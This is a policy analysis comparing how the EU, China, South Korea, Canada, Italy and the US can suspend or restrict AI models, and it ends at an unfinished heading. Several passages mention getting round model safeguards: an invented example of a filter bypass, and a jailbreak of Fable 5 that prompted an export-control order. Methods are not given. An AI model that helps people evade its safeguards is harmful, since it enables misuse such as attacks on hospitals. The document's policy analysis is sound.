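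Article 93 is best suited to a case in which a hosted model helps an attacker break into a hospital. If the hospital is in the Union, the provider of a systemic-risk model would have to report the incident once it knew of the link. The Commission could demand the logs, test the model and request a fix, a restriction or a withdrawal. If the provider appeared to have neglected its duties, the Commission could order the model off the market within days and hear the company afterwards. A single attack may not amount to a systemic risk, which in the Act means harm that can spread at scale, but evidence that the same method would work against hundreds of other hospitals would probably establish one. A withdrawal would require the provider to cut off customers in the Union, but the attacker could continue from an account elsewhere.

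After a model's weights are released, the Commission could make the provider take down the files and warn users, and could fine it for releasing the model without assessing its risks. National authorities could act against companies that had built unlawful products on the weights. These measures would not remove private copies, so the interim ban would be far more useful before publication, if the Commission learned of the planned release in time and could show an apparent breach.

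The Commission cannot stop every developer for six months. Article 93 refers to "the model" of a provider, and each request must be necessary and proportionate given the facts about that model. The Commission could send the same request to ten companies at once, but it would need evidence against each of them. It can adjust the technical thresholds for the systemic-risk category, but this changes who has to assess risks and does not stop anyone from training. A general halt would need a new regulation from the European Parliament and the member states, and the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

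## The EU Code of Practice's rule on when a developer must not proceed

The Commission's powers under Article 93 apply after a developer has decided to go ahead with a model. The rule for that decision is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to stop developing, releasing or using a highly capable model unless it judges the large-scale risks acceptable.

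### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The article does not explicitly require a provider to stop, though a provider can at most infer from the duty to mitigate that it should hold back a model whose risks it has failed to reduce.

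The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The safety chapter is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models. Article 55 lets these providers use a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Following a harmonised standard, which is an official technical standard, creates a legal presumption of conformity, but following the Code does not. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, write that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

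Signing still has advantages. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and they may reduce fines for those that do.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

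Meta declined to sign the Code, which its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government sided with the companies and accused the Commission of forcing US firms to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published model weights, so the Code's limits on release do not bind several of the companies for which they would matter most.

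A company that does not sign the Code must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting Article 55. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, it has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. It does not have to adopt the Code's rule on when not to proceed, but it would have to tell the Office what it does when a model's risks are too high. Releasing the model anyway would be hard to reconcile with the duty to mitigate those risks.

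The Commission could approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity within the Union". It is unclear whether approval would bind a company such as Meta to every measure in the Code.

### From a risk tier to a decision

A signatory must first write a Safety and Security Framework. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model will pass the compute threshold, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Commission expects companies to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, so the Office should often have the framework while the model is still in training.

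Every framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines tiers, which must be measurable and describe what a model can do. The model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The framework also sets out the safeguards required at each tier and gives the company's estimate of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

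The company then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and judges whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must include a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what the model can do and users may get round the safeguards.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with a model's development, release or use if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have not, or can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. They must "not make the model available on the market", or must restrict, withdraw or recall it, "as necessary". They must also add safeguards and assess the risks again. The Commission can request much the same market measures under Article 93 of the AI Act, but the Code commits signatories to taking them on their own initiative.

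### An invented example

A developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It gives planning questions to people without laboratory training, half of whom can use the model while the rest have only the internet. Under the developer's framework, a model that raises the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points reaches a risk tier that requires filters to block dangerous biology answers. The developer sets a safety margin of five points, so it acts at an increase of 15 points.

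The internet group answers 30 per cent of the questions correctly and the model group answers 47 per cent. The 17-point gain is below the risk tier but within the safety margin. The developer has no filters yet, so it finds the risk unacceptable and cannot release the model.

The developer builds the filters and hires testers to attack them. Its framework tolerates one successful attack in 100 attempts, and the testers succeed twice in 1,000. The developer reassesses the risk, sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons, and launches. Two months later, somebody publishes a method that gets past the filters one time in five. The reasons in the report no longer hold, so the developer has to assess the model again. Until it has a fix, it would probably have to limit biology questions to vetted users or withdraw the model.

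With a margin of two points, the developer would have acted at 18 points, so the result of 17 would have passed and the model could have gone on sale without the filters.

### How far the rule binds a company

The developer chooses the tier, the margin and the test, and then judges the result. SB 1047 had the same weakness, because developers wrote their own shutdown triggers. The Code gives a regulator more grounds to challenge the developer, because the framework must be state of the art and the tiers must be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The developer must also justify its criteria in writing and list the conditions under which its justification would fail. Unlike California's officials under SB 53, the AI Office can tell a signatory that a two-point margin is too small, demand the test data and run its own evaluation.

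The Office will mostly review decisions that companies have already carried out. A company does not have to submit its Model Report until it puts the model on the market, and if it is acting in good faith, it can take up to 15 more business days by sending an interim version at once. It does not have to wait for the Office's answer before going ahead.

Outside experts have little formal say over the decision. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators, but they only have to report whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed. This provision may have become weaker during drafting. An example framework that METR based on the third draft, from March 2025, required independent verification for high-stakes decisions. In the version based on the final Code (METR, 2025), outside assessment may inform such decisions. METR cautioned that its example might not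 fully adhere to the Code, so the comparison is only indirect evidence of what changed.

IEU Monitoring (2024) reported that the experts would discuss their first draft with about 1,000 stakeholders and finish four rounds of drafting by April 2025, but the final text appeared three months later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the finished chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models (CSET).

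The rule is harder to drop than a company's own promise, because it is in Measure 4.2 of the Code, which a signatory cannot edit. Anthropic was still a signatory when it dropped its pause pledge, so it remained bound by its commitment under the Code not to proceed at unacceptable risk. The Code does not list competition from less careful rivals as a reason for accepting a risk. However, a company may take rivals' capabilities into account, and might argue that its own model adds little to an existing danger.

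A signatory can avoid the rule by withdrawing its signature at any time, but it would then have to satisfy the Commission by other means. The Code has no penalties of its own. To fine a company that ignored Measure 4.2, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act, most likely the duty to mitigate systemic risk. In the year before such fines became available, the AI Office had promised to treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith.

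The company also decides when a halt ends. It can resume as soon as it finds that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable, whether that takes hours or years. This is close to the conditional pause that Hubinger defended in 2023, with a regulator able to question the company's judgement afterwards.

### Development under a law about the market

Article 2(8) keeps most research and testing before release outside the AI Act, yet Measure 4.2 covers development. One explanation is that signatories have voluntarily agreed to do more than the law requires. If so, the Commission could not fine a company for continuing a risky training run.

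The Act's wording supports a stronger reading. Article 55 refers to risks that stem from a model's development, and under the Commission's guidelines the provider should assess and reduce them from the first large training run. The exclusion can still have an effect if these duties become enforceable only once the provider puts the model on the European market. They could then not be enforced for a model that never reached the market, even if it had been dangerous enough to be worth stealing.

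The guidelines leave the point unsettled. The Commission had promised to clarify what providers must do during development, but little of that clarification reached the final version, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick (Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025)).

Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses of a model, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that models with systemic risk do not qualify. A company that builds its most capable model into a tool for its staff in the Union could therefore owe the full set of duties before it releases the model to customers. Measure 4.2 would also apply, because the Code counts a signatory's own use of a model as use.

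The rule is hard to apply to a training run. The measures it lists for an unacceptable risk concern the market, and ending the run is not among them. Some of the safeguards it calls for, such as teaching the model to refuse certain requests, involve more training, so a company that stopped all development could not repair its model. The sensible reading is that the company must stop making the model more capable until it has dealt with the risk, but the Code does not state this explicitly.

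The company also has some control over when it must judge whether the risk is acceptable. During training, it may run lighter tests at points it chooses. It must do a full assessment, including that judgement, before release, and earlier only if the lighter tests or other evidence show that one is needed.

### The four test situations

When a signatory's tests show, partway through a training run, that its model can give real help with a biological weapon, the company should already have a tier for that risk. If the result reaches the tier, the company checks whether it has the safeguards its framework requires. It may continue training if it concludes that the risk is acceptable for now, for example because the model is in a well-guarded data centre and only a few trusted staff use it. If its security is poor, it must not continue until it has improved its security and reassessed the risk.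 If the company set the tier above the result, it has no duty to pause unless it can foresee that further training will soon make the risk unacceptable.

The company would probably not have to tell the AI Office immediately, because nobody has been hurt and the Model Report is not due until release. The Office encourages informal contact during training, so a cooperative company might mention the result. If an earlier version of the same model is already on sale, the company may have to update its existing report. The Office still could not order the training run to stop. A developer outside the Code would have to rely on its own reading of Article 55, which the Commission could test after release.

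If a hosted model helps an attacker break into a hospital, the signatory must report a serious breach within five days, or within two if the breach seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. If the signatory no longer finds the risk acceptable, it must also restrict or withdraw the model.

For released weights, the rule can do its work only before publication.

It cannot stop all developers for six months, because each signatory assesses its own models and non-signatories have made no such promise.

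## Suspension orders in China, South Korea and Canada

Laws and bills outside Europe and the United States also provide for taking AI services offline, on differing grounds. China's regulators can suspend a service that breaks rules aimed mainly at unlawful content. South Korea's science minister can order a company to stop violating the country's AI law. A Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025 would have let a minister halt the use of a system that seemed about to hurt someone.

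### China's rules on unlawful content

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other central regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The Measures took effect that August and apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including companies that sell access through an API.

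Article 2 of the Measures excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The regulators added this exclusion after public comment on an April draft. The law firm Han Kun (2023) expected it to greatly reduce the compliance burden on developers during research, and to reassure businesses that wanted AI for their own staff. Because of the exclusion, officials cannot use the Measures to halt a training run or a company's internal use of a model.

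Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to promptly take steps "such as stopping generation, stopping transmission, and removal", in the translation that the legal database AGORA reproduces (AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023)). They must then correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it to the authorities. A provider can usually meet the duty to stop illegal content by blocking a topic while the rest of the service keeps running. If a user does something illegal with the service, the provider must warn the user, limit the account or cut it off.

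The duty to stop has a wide trigger because Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or promotes terrorism, violence or obscenity, along with "fake and harmful information". The duty could therefore apply to a chatbot that mocks the political system. It applies to a chatbot that helps a chemist with a dangerous synthesis only if the answer counts as illegal content or the chemist is breaking the law.

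Under Article 21 of the Measures, regulators first apply the penalties in older statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those have no applicable penalty, the responsible regulator can give a warning, criticise the provider publicly or set a deadline for correction. If the provider refuses to correct the problem, or the circumstances are serious, the regulator orders it to suspend the service, so a serious case can go straight to suspension. The Measures set no maximum length for a suspension and no criteria for lifting one.

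The accounting firm PwC (2023) noted that the final Article 21 dropped the April draft's provisions for fines and the termination of a service. The older statutes still allow both, so the change matters less than it seems to. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026, and raised the maximum fine for the worst failures to remove prohibited information to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Regulators can also close a website or app under that law. The amendment also added an article that commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening the monitoring of AI risks, but the article gives no official the power to halt a model. Separate measures of March 2025 require labels on AI-generated content. A group of Chinese scholars drafted a general AI law in 2024, though Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, considers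 its adoption unlikely.

Local officials have used suspension against small services. In 2024 the internet office of Jiulongpo, a district of Chongqing, reportedly made an AI writing website switch off its text generator for 15 days after it produced prohibited content. The order was a short punishment, after which the service could return.

Article 20 deals with foreign services that break Chinese rules. The Cyberspace Administration notifies "relevant organs", which then take technical measures, in practice blocking the service. The order goes to organisations inside China, so the regulator does not need the foreign company to cooperate, whereas the European Commission does. Blocking stops access from China but does not affect the model elsewhere.

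Article 17 also requires a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Chinese regulators have in practice treated this process as an approval that a chatbot needs before its public launch. They can therefore keep a model from the public by withholding approval, rather than suspending it after launch.

### South Korea's order to stop a violation

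South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills, on 26 December 2024. It passed with strong support from both main parties during the crisis that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law (Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it and is also responsible for promoting the AI industry.

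Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the minister. The article is a weak form of threshold-and-safeguard obligation, because the operator does not have to define danger levels in advance or hold back a model that reaches one. Park traces the article partly to SB 1047, but the Korean legislature did not copy the Californian bill's shutdown requirement or its ban on release.

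The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as SB 1047 did, and adds two conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be able to broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Park reports that no Korean model had reached the compute threshold by early 2026. Only a few American models seemed to exceed it, including Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, and GPT-4.5, at 3.8 × 10^26, though he calls such estimates speculative. An operator could also dispute whether its system meets the condition on risk, which requires a judgement about risk before the duty to assess risk applies.

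Under Article 40, headed "Fact-finding investigations" in the Ministry of Science and ICT's official article list (2026), the ministry can investigate a suspected violation and then issue corrective or suspension orders. Lawyers disagree about what justifies a suspension. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes an order to suspend a service that threatens safety. Park treats both kinds of order as responses to non-compliance. Article 40(3) supports his reading, because it lets the minister order the measures needed to stop or correct a violation.

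The choice of reading changes what an order can do. If a developer has failed to send the ministry its risk assessment, stopping the violation means sending the assessment, and the model can stay online. If a developer has left a serious risk unreduced, the minister could argue that the violation continues as long as the service runs, and order the company to take the service down. But if the developer has done everything Article 32 requires and the model still turns out to be dangerous, there is no violation for the minister to order the developer to stop.

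The penalty for disobeying an order is very small. An operator can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and failing to comply with an order. Neglecting the safety duties in Article 32 is not among them, so a developer that never assessed its model's risks would first receive an order and would risk a fine only if it ignored the order. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine would be 0.003 per cent of that revenue. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is about 50 times higher.

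The ministry has also put off using these powers. It promised a guidance period of at least a year before imposing fines, and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation (Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*). The policy also delays orders, since they follow investigations. No suspension order under the Act is publicly known. DeepSeek withdrew its chatbot from Korean app stores for about ten weeks in early 2025 at the request of the privacy regulator, which was enforcing an older law.

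Only foreign developers are likely to make models that exceed the threshold. A foreign operator without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it passes any of several limits, such as 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won from AI services, or a million average daily users in Korea. The representative submits the safety results, and the foreign company is liable if the representative fails to do so, according to Chambers' *A New Era for AI*. A fine for defying a suspension or corrective order can also bring a company under this requirement, according to the US International Trade Administration. The Act has no equivalent of China's Article 20, so if a company with no staff or assets in Korea ignored an order, the minister would have to use another law to block its service.

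The minister can also issue orders against operators of "high-impact" AI, who must manage risks and arrange human oversight. The Act defines high-impact AI by area of use, such as energy supply, medical devices, hiring or loan decisions. But the ministry's guidelines exclude companies that only use AI internally to develop their own products or services, and they cover hiring only when it is fully automated. Officials have said that few uses other than highly automated driverless cars currently qualify as high-impact.

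The Act may still change. A lawmaker's bill to delay enforcement for three years failed in 2025, but the presidential council on AI strategy has told the ministry to prepare amendments. The ministry has since opened an early review in which industry, academics and civic groups can propose changes (MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*). Park, who helped to shape the council's plans, wants clearer roles for developers and the businesses that use their products, but he is not asking for a stronger power to order a stop.

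### Canada's proposed order to cease using a system

According to Park, the Korean term "high-impact AI" comes from a Canadian bill. It replaced "high-risk AI" when the Korean parliament consolidated its AI bills in November 2024. The Canadian bill lapsed less than two months later.

Innovation minister François-Philippe Champagne introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also proposed to rewrite Canada's privacy law for businesses. Under section 17, the minister could order a person responsible for a high-impact system to stop using it or making it available if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that its use posed a serious risk of imminent harm. According to the law firm Blakes, the minister could delegate this power to a new AI and Data Commissioner inside the ministry, along with powers to demand records and order audits.

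Unlike the Chinese and Korean orders, this one did not require the minister to show that the company had broken a rule. The harm also did not have to be large. The bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. A system about to injure one patient could therefore have met the test, whereas SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophes.

The words "cease using it" would have applied to a company that used a dangerous system only internally, a case the EU AI Act leaves unclear, but not to a company that was still training the system. The bill did not limit how long an order could last.

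The minister could have filed the order with the Federal Court, which could have enforced it as its own, so a company that ignored it would have risked contempt. BLG (2022) notes that the minister could also have published information about a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, which could have warned users before the company obeyed. Separate criminal penalties of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever was greater, would have applied to reckless deployment that caused serious harm.

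As introduced, the bill left the criteria for high-impact systems to later regulation, so it was unclear whom the minister could order to stop. After criticism from opposition MPs and outside groups, Champagne proposed changes in 2023 and summarised them that November in a letter to the committee studying the bill (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a marked-up text, shows a schedule of uses replacing the criteria to be set by regulation. The uses included employment decisions, health care, biometric identification and policing. The amended text also defined general-purpose systems, a category the original bill lacked.

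In a November 2022 debate on the bill, transcribed by openparliament.ca (2022), an MP said that one minister would have too much responsibility for too many different rules, and that the government could exempt public bodies of its choosing. According to OpenMedia, a digital rights group, the Assembly of First Nations objected that the commissioner would not be independent and called the exemption for defence and intelligence agencies "chilling". Both objections apply directly to section 17, because the innovation minister, whose department promotes Canadian technology companies, would have decided when to stop one of their products, and could not have stopped a system used by the security services.

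Other groups thought the bill covered too little. The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* reports complaints that it ignored harms to groups or to society as a whole. That gap would also have narrowed the power to stop a system, because one that spread election falsehoods might have damaged the country without hurting any identifiable person. OpenMedia wanted outright bans on some uses, such as facial recognition in public places. Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* describes 23 recommendations from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, many of them about rights.

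Businesses objected to the drafting and the penalties. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce wanted a definition of AI closer to the OECD's (*Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) Amendment Feedback*, 2024). A committee member told a witness that people in the industry were uneasy about the lack of detail and about criminal liability (openparliament.ca). The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), writing for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, opposed the whole approach and thought Canada should wait and follow the United States and the United Kingdom.

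The bill was still in committee when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, the day Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and any government bill that has not passed, so no minister ever had the power to issue the order, and no court had to decide how soon a harm must be to count as imminent.

### Unlawful content, non-compliance and imminent harm

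Suppose a chatbot that advises patients on medicines starts recommending a lethal dose of a common drug. In China, the provider would probably have to stop those answers as "fake and harmful information", and regulators could suspend the service if it refused. In South Korea, the ministry would first have to establish that the company had neglected a duty. It might find that the chatbot was not high-impact AI, because its guidelines on health care focus on services in which medical professionals cannot intervene. In Canada, the minister could have ordered the company to withdraw the chatbot the same day, if it fell within the health care category.

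China's trigger for suspension is the easiest to prove, since officials can type a question and read the answer, but it is a poor measure of danger. Under it, officials could suspend a harmless chatbot for its political answers, and they might have no grounds to suspend a model that can break into computers but never produces forbidden text.

Non-compliance is also fairly easy to prove from documents that the company must keep or submit. Requiring it before an order protects companies from arbitrary suspension, because a company that meets its duties knows it cannot be stopped. But the power is weak where the duties are vague. Article 32 requires risk management without saying how much risk is too much, so the minister would find it hard to show that a company with a long risk assessment and a weak safeguard had broken the law.

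Imminent harm is the only one of these triggers that depends on the danger itself. Officials have to predict the harm, and the Canadian bill would have made that easier by requiring reasonable grounds to believe in the risk instead of proof. But officials still could not have acted early. If a model can help someone build a weapon over two years of laboratory work, the harm is not imminent when the model goes on sale, and by the time it is, withdrawing the model may not help.

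### The four test situations

| | China | South Korea | Canada (lapsed bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | No power under the Measures | Risk duties above 10^26 operations; order only for a violation | No power over training |
| Hosted model | Provider must act against the attacker and report; suspension for refusal or a serious violation | Order if the developer neglected its duties | Order if further harm was imminent and the system was high-impact |
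| Released weights | Can suspend public services built on the weights and block foreign ones | Order to the developer, if it broke a duty | Orders to businesses using the model |
| All developers at once | No general halt, but regulators can hold up new public launches | No power | No power |

Of the three countries' laws, South Korea's comes closest to covering a model in training that tests show can help with a biological weapon. Article 32 covers the system's whole life, so a developer that ignored the test result would be violating the Act before any customer had used the model. But the duties apply only once total computation reaches a threshold, and a training run may be only halfway there when the result appears. A developer that secured the weights and kept training could also say it had reduced the risk.

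If an attacker uses a hosted model to break into a hospital, the Korean ministry's policy would allow an investigation even during the guidance period, at least if patients had died. The Canadian minister could have acted without first establishing who was at fault, but a general-purpose chatbot might not have fallen under any of the scheduled uses. A Chinese provider would have to cut off or restrict the attacker's account, which is often the quickest remedy, though the attacker could open another one.

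China's focus on services helps regulators once a developer has released a model's weights. A business that puts the downloaded model on a public website becomes a provider itself, and regulators can suspend its service without involving the original developer. The Canadian order could also have applied to companies other than the developer, but the minister would have had to identify each one.

Only China could come close to halting a whole class of models without a new law. Its regulators could stop approving new chatbots for six months. Chinese companies would release no new models to the public during that time, but they could keep training them.

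## Orders that took models offline under older laws, in Italy and the United States

The two best-known government halts of a leading AI service relied on laws that were not written with AI models in mind. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against ChatGPT, and the service was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off worldwide.

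### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Processing means almost anything a company does with information about people, including collecting it to train a model.

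On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president issued an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. The other commissioners ratified it on 8 April. In its announcement, reproduced by VareseNews (2023), the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data and had no legal basis for collecting it. It also mentioned a leak on 20 March of users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the final decision, adds that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although it meant the service for people over 13.

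The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain how it was complying, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so the order on data processing in effect closed the service.

The company's managers met the commissioners by video on 5 April and then asked them to lift the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine conditions. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet seven of them, including publishing a notice about its use of data in training, letting people object to that use and correct or delete false information about themselves, and asking users' ages. It had more time to plan a proper age check and to run a public information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.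 The Garante promised to suspend its order once OpenAI had met those seven conditions, but reserved the right to act again. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model or take it offline elsewhere. The Garante did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law until November 2024, 19 months after the halt. If OpenAI had ignored the order, it would have risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The AI Act's percentage for model providers is lower, at 3 per cent. The GDPR also applies before a product goes on sale, so an authority could in principle bar a company from training on personal data, though not on the ground that the resulting model would be dangerous.

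The Garante issued a similar order on 30 January 2025 against the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The order had no effect on downloaded copies of DeepSeek's model weights, which people could run without sending the companies any data.

### Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

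Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement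 covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

The requirement applied immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans who needed no licence. Its other models stayed online.

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no supporting facts. The immediate cause of the order was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, officials had asked Anthropic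 to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort after the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the danger. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws in the company's tests.

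These tests come from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from the result. But Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate in its letter.

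### A licence requirement sent by letter

The order was an "is informed" letter, a notice that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send privately to one company, telling it that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, discussed it in those terms before a House committee in July (S&P Global (2026)), and the sentence that Bloomberg quoted matches that form. Anthropic called the order a directive to suspend access, and the headline of TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* called it an executive order.

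The letter therefore imposed a licensing requirement, not an outright ban, and Anthropic could have applied for permission to serve particular foreign users. But it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, too many to apply for individually. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A chip exporter has a manageable list of customers and can hold back a shipment while it applies.

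Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries.

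The penalties under export control law are much heavier than those in the AI laws, and much harder to treat as a business cost because they include prison. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### How access came back

Anthropic engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, letting the company provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Fable 5 still required a licence. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

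On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests from programmers. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic also agreed to notify the government of malicious activity involving its models, and the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*).

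The public learned these terms mainly from journalists who had seen the letters. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised officials early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards before broad release.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. The White House had asked for this limit because of the model's advanced capabilities, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of government access process "the long-term default". Its announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, described the limit as a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the following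 weeks.

OpenAI's decision was formally voluntary, with no reported letter or licence requirement, but two weeks earlier the government had in effect shut down a competitor's best models. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies that did not follow the order's process knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

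### Whether answering a prompt is an export

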